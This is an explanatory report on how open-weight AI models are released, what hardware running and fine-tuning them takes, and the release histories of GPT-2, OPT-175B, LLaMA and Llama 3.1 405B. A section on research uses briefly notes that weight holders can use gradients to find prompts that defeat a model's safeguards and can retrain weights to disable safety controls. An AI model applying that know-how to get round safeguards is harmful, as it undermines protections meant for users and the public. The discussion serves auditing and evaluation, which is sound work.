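# How open-weight AI models are released, and who can run the largest ones

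## What open weights are and what it takes to run them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer lets other people download its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training. OpenAI released the 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The newspaper Mint noted that most consumers would be unable to use its full abilities. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter article from June 2026, counts six large developers in three countries that release competitive open-weight models. It cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the best of these models are about four months behind the best closed models.

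The file costs little to download, but running the model can take hardware that few individuals or universities own.

### Weights, tokens and experts

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, which the model multiplies by its weights, layer after layer. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. During training, the developer repeatedly feeds in text, measures how far off the model's predictions are and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in training.

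A dense model uses every weight in every pass. Many of the largest models instead use a mixture of experts, in which some layers hold a set of parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model therefore has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number that are active, meaning used for a given token. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion total parameters and 12.9 billion active ones, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 has about 37 billion active parameters out of roughly 700 billion, according to the blog post *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026).

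The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token needs. It doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the router may pick different experts for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory.

### Open weights, open source and hosted access

A developer who publishes a model's weights usually keeps the training data, training code and methods private. An open-source model comes with those too, and AI Central gives OLMo, from the research institute AI2, as an example. People often use "open source" loosely for models that are only open-weight. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot check which texts it learned from or rebuild it from scratch. Licences set what a downloader may lawfully do, and they vary independently of how much the developer releases.

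With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers. Users send and receive text through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are available only this way. Companies also host open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware to run them.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. Only the developer can use a fully closed system, and outsiders may not even know it exists; Google's image generator Imagen was a publicly known example. In a staged release, the developer makes a system available in steps and studies possible harms between them. Hosted access lets people use a system through a ready-made interface, as with the image generator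 Midjourney, while API access lets them write programs that query the model and sometimes train it further. With a downloadable system, outsiders get the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data. With a fully open system, such as the multilingual model BLOOM, they get everything.

Developers can open hosted, API and downloadable systems to the public or gate them by choosing who gets access. Solaiman doubted that gating works for downloads, because anyone who has the file can pass it on, but still considered it a barrier worth having. Leaks can also undermine a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

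More open releases make outside auditing and research easier but misuse harder to control, and the gradient was meant to show this trade-off. Some cases fit it awkwardly. Staged release is more a way of moving between forms of access than a form of access itself. Solaiman also placed each system by its original release method, so GPT-2 appears as "staged" although it had long been downloadable. To follow a particular model, it is clearer to ask separately what the developer released, to whom, and when.

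### Available or accessible

Solaiman noted in 2023 that a downloadable model may be too large for most people to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) expands on this point, calling a component available once its developer has released it and accessible only if people can use it. The paper groups the obstacles to access into three categories: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, software tools and the skill needed to use them), and utility (whether the model does what a given group needs, such as handling their language or accepting long documents).

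In a comparison of four models, the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were available to everyone, but running it in a reduced-precision form took at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips. At about $25,000 each in early 2025, the chips cost $200,000 before servers and electricity. Renting the same model from a hosting company cost about $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million of output.

A model can also be widely accessible without its weights being released. In a May 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) observed that a closed model with a simple chat window can reach a mass audience, including bad actors, citing the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion, who had used ChatGPT. *Beyond Release* supplies categories but no threshold at which a model counts as accessible. For the very largest models, however, resourcing comes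 first, and it can be calculated.

### How much memory the weights take

Models of this size run on accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips with their own fast memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of it. A node is one server, usually with eight accelerators. The basic sum, as Raschka, in *LLM Memory Calculator*, sets it out, is

memory for weights in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

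The number of bits per weight is the model's precision. Developers have commonly trained models in a mixture of 32 and 16 bits, and anyone can then quantize the weights, which means storing them in fewer bits, essentially by rounding. *Transformer Math 101* (2023), a guide from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that models can go from 32 bits to 16 or even 8 without a substantial loss of performance. Quantizing to 4 bits takes more care, and 4-bit formats also store some scaling factors (one for each block of 32 weights in the format MXFP4), so the files are slightly larger than the formula gives.

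The table uses a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion total parameters, 40 billion of them active. Running a model takes up to 20% more memory than its weights alone, according to EleutherAI's rule of thumb, and the table includes the full 20%.

| Precision | Memory for weights | 80 GB accelerators, weights alone | 80 GB accelerators, with 20% added | Whole eight-accelerator nodes |
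|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,000 GB | 25 | 30 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 1,000 GB | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 500 GB | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The last column often matters most to a buyer because accelerators inside one server exchange data much faster than accelerators in different servers, and software for a single server is simpler to set up. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) therefore concludes that quantization helps most when it lets a model fit on a single GPU or node. Going from 8 bits to 4 does that here.

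The formula also helps catch mistakes. Solaiman and colleagues put DeepSeek V3 at about 1.3 terabytes (TB, thousands of GB) in its native 8-bit form, but roughly 700 billion parameters at one byte each take up about 0.7 TB. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, because the eight 141 GB chips the paper recommends have a total of 1.13 TB of memory, which is too little to hold a 1.3 TB model.

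### Working memory for long inputs

Weights are a fixed cost. On top of them comes a store that grows with the length of the text. To produce each new token, the model compares it with all the earlier ones, and recomputing everything about those earlier tokens at every step would be very slow. The software instead saves two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Its size is

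cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the heads are units in each layer that make these comparisons in parallel. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, works this out for Llama 2 13B. With 40 layers, 40 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, a text of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 GB. The weights take 26 GB, so four such conversations at once outweigh the model.

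Later designs let several heads share one set of keys and values. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for 128,000 tokens takes 68.7 GB in Llama 2 7B, without this sharing, and 17.2 GB in the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, which uses it.

All users of a machine can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. For Llama 405B with 64,000 tokens of text, *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on generation speed, gives a cache size of 15.75 GB for one user and 504 GB for 32. Solaiman and colleagues give 123 GB for one user of the same model at 128,000 tokens, about four times what the *LIMINAL* figure would scale to at that length. Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, including the precision of the cache, which is worth checking before relying on them.

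The 20% allowance in the table is enough for a few users with fairly short texts. The 4-bit version of the invented model leaves 140 GB free on a 640 GB node, but a handful of people working with long documents could fill that.

### How fast it can go

Fitting the model into memory does not make it quick. For every new token the chip has to read the active weights out of memory, along with the cache, and when it serves a single user this reading takes longer than the arithmetic does. *Framing LLM Inference* describes each step in these terms. Leaving out the cache, a simple ceiling follows:

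top speed for one user in tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its memory, which is 3.35 TB per second for an H100. Patel and Singh apply the formula to a dense model with 70 billion parameters and get 24 tokens per second at 16 bits per parameter and 96 at 4 bits.

The invented model's 40 billion active weights take up 80 GB at 16 bits, 40 GB at 8 and 20 GB at 4. One H100's bandwidth would allow about 42, 84 and 168 tokens per second, respectively. But the model needs several chips, which can read their shares of the weights at the same time. If they divided the reading perfectly, eight H100s running the 4-bit version would have a ceiling of 1,340 tokens per second. The 16-bit version would need thirty-two H100s to reach the same ceiling, because it has four times as many bytes to read.

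Real systems run well below this ceiling. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of NVIDIA chip with one user at a time. In the main test, the slow, cheap L4 reached about 81% of its ceiling and the faster H100 only 27%. A good part of the gap came from the fixed time the computer takes to launch each small piece of work on the chip, which makes up a larger share of the total on a fast chip. When Chen removed most of that overhead, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%. A trillion-parameter model spread over many chips also spends time passing results between them. According to *Inference economics of language models*, doubling bandwidth alone would cut the time per token by around 20% or less when texts are short. The formula can therefore be used to rule out a machine, but it doesn't reliably predict the speed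 that machine will reach.

That ceiling also applies only to a single user. When a mixture-of-experts model serves many people at once, their tokens go to different experts and together use nearly all the weights. *Entries for July 14, 2026* therefore counts total parameters for each step of a shared service. On the eight H100s, reading all 500 GB at every step lowers the ceiling to about 54 tokens per second for each user. But each read produces a token for every user, so the cost per token falls steeply as the number of users grows, until caches fill the memory or the arithmetic becomes the slow part. A hosting company with hundreds of simultaneous customers benefits from this, while a research group with one or two users pays for the same eight chips and leaves most of their capacity idle.

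### Why changing a model costs more than running it

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on new examples, to alter how it behaves. Every weight then needs extra numbers alongside it. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, itemised them for the standard method, which stores weights in 16 bits and updates them with an algorithm called Adam:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself;
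- 2 bytes for its gradient, which measures how the error would change if the weight moved slightly;
- 4 bytes for a second copy of the weight in 32 bits, because the updates are often so small that 16-bit rounding would erase them;
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square.

That makes 16 bytes per parameter for training, compared with 2 for running the model at the same precision. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 3 GB to store and at least 24 GB to train. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 16 TB, which is the total memory of 200 accelerators with 80 GB each.

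Training also has to keep activations, the network's intermediate results, in memory until it has computed the gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that these take about 60 GB for GPT-2 when it trains on 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens at a time, or 8 GB if the software recomputes most of them when needed. Their technique, ZeRO, divides the 16 bytes per parameter among many machines so that no machine keeps a redundant copy, but the machines together must still hold all 16.

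By EleutherAI's figures, an optimizer that stores its averages in 8 bits reduces training memory to 10 bytes per parameter. Solaiman and colleagues quote 3.25 TB for full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, or about 8 bytes per parameter, while the standard count gives nearly 6.5 TB. The higher figure is the right one for planning standard training.

Freezing the original weights saves much more memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each large one. The model passes the large matrix's input through the pair as well and adds the result to the large matrix's output. If a layer has a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, or 100 million weights, a pair measuring 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000 has 320,000 weights, 0.32% as many. Only those need gradients and running averages. At that ratio, the invented trillion-weight model would have 3.2 billion trainable weights,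 which take 51 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen trillion still has to be in memory, where it takes 2,000 GB at 16 bits per weight. A variant called QLoRA keeps the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which brings the total to roughly 550 GB plus activations.

AI Central writes that LoRA can adapt a model in hours on a single high-end GPU. This is true of models whose frozen weights fit on one GPU, but the largest releases are far too big. Solaiman and colleagues write that methods like LoRA can perform somewhat worse than full fine-tuning.

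### What researchers can do with the weights

Auditors have black-box access to a model when they can only send it inputs and look at its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that people who hold the weights can examine a model much more thoroughly, and most of what they gain falls under four kinds of work.

People who run an open-weight model themselves can read its activations while it processes a text and look for patterns that accompany, for example, false statements. They can also change the activations during the run to test whether a pattern affects the answer. A hosted service normally gives users no access to activations.

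People who have a model's weights can compute gradients, which help them find prompts that defeat its safeguards by showing which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. Users of a hosted model have to rely on trial and error. Attacks found with gradients are stronger, so they are a harder test of the model's safeguards.

People who download a model's weights can retrain it. Solaiman warned in 2023 that downloadable weights make it easier to wear down or disable safety controls, and an evaluator has to try this to find out how much work it takes. Some companies sell fine-tuning of hosted models, but they set the terms and can watch what the customer does.

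They can also repeat a result, because a downloaded file stays the same. A hosted model can change without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, or be withdrawn. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in June 2026, AI Central noted that every application built on them had to switch models or stop working. Anyone trying to repeat an experiment on one of those models through the API would have been unable to do so.

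*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum that any auditor should get, because it works on any design of model and shows how the system behaves in actual use. The second advantage matters because a hosted product often has filters that a downloaded copy lacks, and tests on the weights alone would miss them. Weights also leave out what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information, such as the training data, the methods and the developer's internal test results. Without this information, a researcher who finds a strange behaviour may be unable to trace its source.

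These kinds of work need different amounts of hardware. Reading activations takes little more memory than running the model, if the software exposes them. Computing gradients with respect to a prompt requires storing activations for the whole pass, but not the 12 bytes per parameter that the optimizer uses. Full retraining requires both. A university group with one eight-accelerator node could read activations from the invented trillion-parameter model at 4 bits and might be able to compute gradients for short prompts. Full retraining would take about 25 such nodes.

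## GPT-2, OPT-175B and LLaMA: staged release and gated access before 2024

The largest version of GPT-2 was 3 GB and fitted on an ordinary graphics card in 2019, so whether people could use it depended almost entirely on whether OpenAI gave them the file. On 14 February 2019 the company announced the model but declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the model was trained on 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages and could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

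OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a paper, the code for generating text and the smallest of four versions of the model, but withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

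### GPT-2 in four steps

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but set no other timetable. It did not adopt the name or the plan of a staged release until May, when it released the second version and began sharing the two largest versions privately with selected partners.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Readers' credibility score, out of 10 |
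|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 0.25 GB | not tested |
| May | 355 million | 0.7 GB | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 GB | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 6.91 |

OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, but these are the same models.

Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, expected the larger versions of GPT-2 to be more open to misuse and wanted to learn from releasing the smaller ones first. By May, OpenAI also believed that many groups could train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version, which made withholding it less useful.

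### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested how believable readers found GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, a person picked the most readable three or four of every 20 outputs. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. In its August post, OpenAI gave credibility figures for one group of readers, 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the newspaper, and wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing models.

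Hand-picking shows what a patient propagandist could achieve. Kreps and McCain removed the human editor for their second study, which produced the scores in the table. Software cleaned up 300 stories from each version, and 200 online respondents per version each read one and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The gap between the two largest versions was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away, but one who read a story from the 355-million-parameter version about two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea did not.

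OpenAI took the small gain from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters as a reason to release the largest version. But it had already released the 774-million version in August, before the second study in October. If the two versions were about equally persuasive, the August release had already created most of the risk the study measured. The study's evidence was also narrow. Every story was generated from the first sentence of one newspaper article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and the published results include no score for a human-written story on the same scale.

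GPT-2's text was harder to detect than OpenAI's best results suggested. OpenAI first tested a simple classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs, using an even mix of human and machine text, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. Those figures rose to 97% and 93% when the model could choose only among its 40 most likely next words, so a spammer could partly evade the classifier by removing that limit. OpenAI also built a stronger detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, which was right about 95% of the time for the largest GPT-2.

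In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detection system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are synthetic and that a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five flags in six would be mistakes. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990 human posts, and about one flag in ten would be a mistake.

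Fine-tuning increased the risks. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. The fine-tuned models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and produced text in line with each ideology. In a small sample, a detector from the makers of GROVER, a similar model that generates news stories, missed most of this text. But it rarely flagged human writing, so even a few flags on one network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion.

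Two more universities had early access. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked after fine-tuning. OpenAI gave partners the model itself under a legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both. Under the model agreement, partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks, send it manuscripts 30 days before submitting them to a publisher, and get its written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

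That gave OpenAI a good deal of control over the people assessing its product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their place over unflattering findings.

### Whether the delay bought useful time

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the largest version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how they adapted GROVER's code, rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had voted up, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing from Google. Neither student had worked on language models before. On most of the test texts,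 their model predicted words about as well as OpenAI's did. They argued that others could easily do the same and that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His decision was voluntary, and one group choosing to publish was enough to make a replica public.

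Staging therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months, from February to August. By the November release, a determined user could already get one elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a full staged release.

During the six months, OpenAI and its partners learned that they couldn't reliably detect generated text from the text alone, and that websites would do better to watch signals such as posting times and networks of accounts. In May, OpenAI published a large set of outputs from all four versions, including those it was withholding, which let outside researchers work on detection too. However, a company could do much of this work before releasing any version. OpenAI also wanted to give people time to become more sceptical of what they read,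 but Solaiman and colleagues don't report measuring whether that happened.

It is harder to say whether the delay prevented harm. OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no working tools, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. This monitoring could not have detected misuse by a careful government or criminal group. The delay may have helped, but it seems more likely that GPT-2 was not worth misusing, because according to the 2019 report it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from the model without close human supervision.

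Critics at the time objected as much to OpenAI's announcement as to its decision to withhold the full model. The digital-rights group EFF warned that it was risky to hint at dangers without backing them up. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended OpenAI, arguing that progress in the field would be sustainable only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. Other developers copied OpenAI's staged release in 2019, including the makers of GROVER.

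A delay like this lasts only while the model is hard to replicate, and replication gets cheaper over time. By May 2024, one server with eight accelerators could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

### OPT-175B: open up to 66 billion parameters

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, and offered it only through an API. In May 2022 Meta released a family of models designed to match GPT-3 in size and performance. Anyone could download the models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, although the 66-billion version came slightly later. Researchers had to apply for the largest, OPT-175B. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) lists the eligible applicants as academics, people in government and civil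 society, and industrial research laboratories. The whole family had a non-commercial licence.

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and wanted researchers to establish the largest model's limitations first. That model, OPT-175B, produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 in their tests, and they had applied no safety training because they aimed to replicate GPT-3. They published the smaller models so that others could study how behaviour changes with size, and the largest so that researchers would not have to use a great deal of energy training another. Training OPT-175B emitted an estimated 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about twice that with trial runs and downtime, compared with an estimated 500 tons for GPT-3.

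Meta's researchers did not explain why they openly released the models up to 66 billion parameters but restricted access to OPT-175B, and they reported no danger that appeared only in the larger model. They seem to have restricted it more because it was the counterpart of GPT-3 than because it crossed any measured threshold.

The paper also shows the limits of hosted access for researchers. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published results on one reading test through OpenAI's API. OPT-175B did much better than the hosted GPT-3 on a hate-speech test, and they suspected that the API might be adding safety controls to the original model, but they could not check this with only API access.

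Meta also published the training logbook, in which engineers recorded day by day what went wrong. They trained the model on 992 accelerators, and over two months hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. When the error rose sharply, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and tried again. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but switched back when progress stalled.

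Papers usually leave out such details, which make a large difference to cost. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, compared the computation training required with the dates in the 114-page log. At the speed Meta reported, training would have taken about 33 days without interruptions, but it took 56 to 63, so the machines were doing useful work only 52% to 59% of the time. Anyone who had budgeted for 33 days would have run out of money about halfway through. Connor Leahy, by then at EleutherAI, told IEEE Spectrum that the logbook was unprecedented as far as he knew, but that a model available only on request and for non-commercial use "falls short of truly open".

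Meta (2022) reported in July that more than 4,500 people and institutions had requested access to OPT-175B and it had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. That is roughly one grant for every seven requests, but Meta was still working through the queue and one institution may have sent several requests, so the ratio doesn't show how many applicants were rejected. Staff checked each form by hand and gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a university or laboratory address and described their project in detail.

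Successful applicants still needed hardware that could run OPT-175B. Its weights take up 350 GB at 16 bits each, and Meta's software ran it on 16 of NVIDIA's older V100 accelerators. Few people outside well-equipped institutions had that many, so the hardware requirement excluded many of the same people as Meta's application form.

### LLaMA leaks

Meta's next family of models removed that second barrier. *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, presents models of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta deliberately kept them small and trained them on more text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens. On benchmarks they matched or beat much larger models, including GPT-3. The largest takes 130 GB at 16 bits, which fits on two 80 GB accelerators. The smallest takes 14 GB at 16 bits, or about 3.5 GB when quantized to 4 bits, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

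Hardware was no longer the main barrier, so access to LLaMA depended on Meta's approval. The company kept the non-commercial licence and the categories of applicant it had used for OPT-175B, and decided each case individually "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". This time it required approval for every size of the model, including sizes far smaller than some it had let anyone download in 2022.

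Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA's weights lasted a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported. The link was to a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent copyright complaints to sites that hosted copies, and Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes a complaint that took a user's repository offline, but the torrents kept circulating. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness.

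Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all" because malicious users who looked for the model could get it, while the general public still largely lacked access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that nobody yet knew what such models could do, so each wide release risked someone finding a dangerous ability. Both were describing what might happen, and neither article documents any harm from the leaked weights.

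In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. Hawley's office said in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) that Meta's vetting appeared to have been minimal. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

Meta loosened access with Llama 2, which it released in July 2023 free of charge for research and commercial use, noting that more than 100,000 people had requested the first version. Fortune (2023) reported that the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission and barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve competing language models. Other users mainly had to accept the terms on a web page, whereas Meta had asked OPT-175B applicants to show that they were researchers with a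 project. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* tells users to read the licence, fill in their details and tick a box, and says they can expect an approval email within one working day. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in about a week.

### How a download gate works today

Many developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets online. Models there are ungated by default, but any developer can turn on a gate that requires visitors to log in and share their contact details before downloading the files. The developer can also ask for other information, such as the applicant's company and country, or add a box in which the applicant promises not to use the model commercially.

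According to Hugging Face, the default setting for a gated model is automatic approval, which lets in every user who completes the form, whether or not anyone reads the answers. A developer who wants to choose who gets access has to turn on manual approval and accept or reject each request. Access goes to individuals, never to an organisation, so ten colleagues on one project need ten approvals.

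The developer can see who is waiting, who has access and who has been refused, and can download a report of the requests. Hugging Face explains that the developer can also withdraw access at any time under either setting. Withdrawal blocks further downloads but does not affect a copy the user already has, which runs without contacting the website.

Automatic approval gives a developer a mailing list and evidence that each user accepted the licence. That evidence may help in a legal dispute, at least against users who gave their real names. With manual approval, the developer also judges each applicant, based mostly on what the applicant has written.

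### The arguments over gating

Gating has fairly modest benefits, which don't depend on preventing every leak. Researchers get the model sooner than the wider public, and the developer has some idea of who has it. Gating also deters casual misuse, because someone who must give a name and wait for an answer may not bother. OpenAI expected its staged release to affect mainly people with low or middling skills and resources, and the same is probably true of gating.

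Critics reply that gated access selects applicants poorly. Meta's priorities for OPT-175B favoured applicants with publications and institutional addresses, which suited established academics better than independent researchers or newcomers. Decisions can also be inconsistent. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user describes being refused a model there after Meta's website had let them download it. Another thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, concerns unanswered requests for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. These two complaints show that applicants may get no explanation, though not how common the problem is.

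Two proposals would make gated access fairer. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues suggested that a shared system could vet researchers once and then let them use several models on the same terms, much as geneticists share genomic data. They also wanted to avoid disadvantaging researchers with little computing power. Under Bommasani and colleagues' proposal, a neutral board, rather than the developer, would choose early testers. Somebody would have to pay for the vetting under either proposal.

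Leaks are harder to deal with, because each approval adds another person who could cause one. If every recipient has a small, independent chance p of leaking the file, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of recipients. Take p as one in a thousand, purely for illustration. With four recipients, the number of GPT-2's partner institutions, the chance is 0.4%. With 668, the number of entities that had OPT-175B by July 2022, it is about 49%, and with 10,000 it is practically 100%. Real recipients differ in how careful they are, and one institution may hold several copies, but the pattern is clear enough. A gate that admits enough people to satisfy its critics will probably leak, and one that is tight enough to hold will exclude most of the researchers it was meant to serve.

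Even without a leak, a gate is less effective when other people upload copies of the model. In the thread about unanswered requests, someone advises the applicant to download an ungated version of the same model from another account, and names Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software. Anyone who does this bypasses Meta's approval process. The people most likely to keep waiting are those whose employer or university requires the official copy, and they are probably not the people the gate is meant to stop.

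A developer that wants to be able to reverse a release has to keep the weights on its own computers. OpenAI did this for some of its GPT-2 partners with the secure interface, and in 2026 Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were both available through hosted access before their weights were due. Outside researchers cannot examine a model's internals while access is limited in this way.

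## Llama 3.1 405B and the shared service that lets academics study it

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with light access restrictions similar to Llama 2's, and for most researchers, running the model was harder than downloading it. It was close to the best of its day. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) rates the Llama 3.1 family as comparable to closed models such as GPT-4 on several benchmarks. OPT-175B and LLaMA had been responses to GPT-3, a model from 2020, whereas Llama 3.1 405B let outsiders examine a model near the frontier if they had the servers to run it.

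The model is dense, and its weights take up 810 GB at 16 bits each. The deployment guide *Llama 3.1 405B* calculates that the weights alone need 11 H100 accelerators, and that a text of 128,000 tokens raises that to 12. The guide uses two full nodes, whose 16 accelerators would have cost about $400,000 in early 2025.

### How Meta fitted it onto one server

Meta also published an 8-bit version, which runs on a single eight-accelerator node. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the software first multiplies a group of numbers by a scaling factor that spreads them over the available range. If a whole matrix shares one factor, a single very large number can squeeze the others into a small part of that range. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, reports that the 405B model was sensitive to some kinds of quantization, and that Meta therefore gave each row of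 a matrix its own factor. According to NVIDIA, the weight factors are fixed in advance, while the software calculates the activation factors for each token.

Meta left some parts of the model at 16 bits. According to a reply in the Hugging Face thread *What are the differences between yours and meta's offical one?*, these are the entire first and last layers and, in all the layers between, the matrices of the attention mechanism, which compares each token with earlier ones. By the reply's count, Meta converted 325 billion of the 410 billion parameters to 8 bits. The model then takes up about 495 GB, which leaves 145 GB free on a node of eight H100s. According to the thread, Neural Magic, a company that compresses models, converted 406 billion parameters in its version and saved another 80 GB.

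Meta checked the result by scoring both versions' answers with a reward model, a separate model that rates answers for quality. The scores had almost the same distribution at 8 bits as at 16. Meta did not rely on benchmarks because they often showed no loss even without the row-by-row scaling and the other precautions. According to the Hugging Face thread, Neural Magic's version achieved "99.9% recovery". This figure presumably refers to benchmark scores, which Meta had found too lenient a test.

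NVIDIA also offered a way to fit the model onto two accelerators by storing the weights in 4 bits. The weights still take up a little over 200 GB, which is more than two 80 GB H100s can hold.

### From a laptop to a shared copy

A university group without a suitable server can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NDIF keeps large open-weight models running on shared accelerators and lets researchers read and alter, free of charge, what happens inside them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe the design in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), and they tested it in a pilot programme on Llama 3.1 405B.

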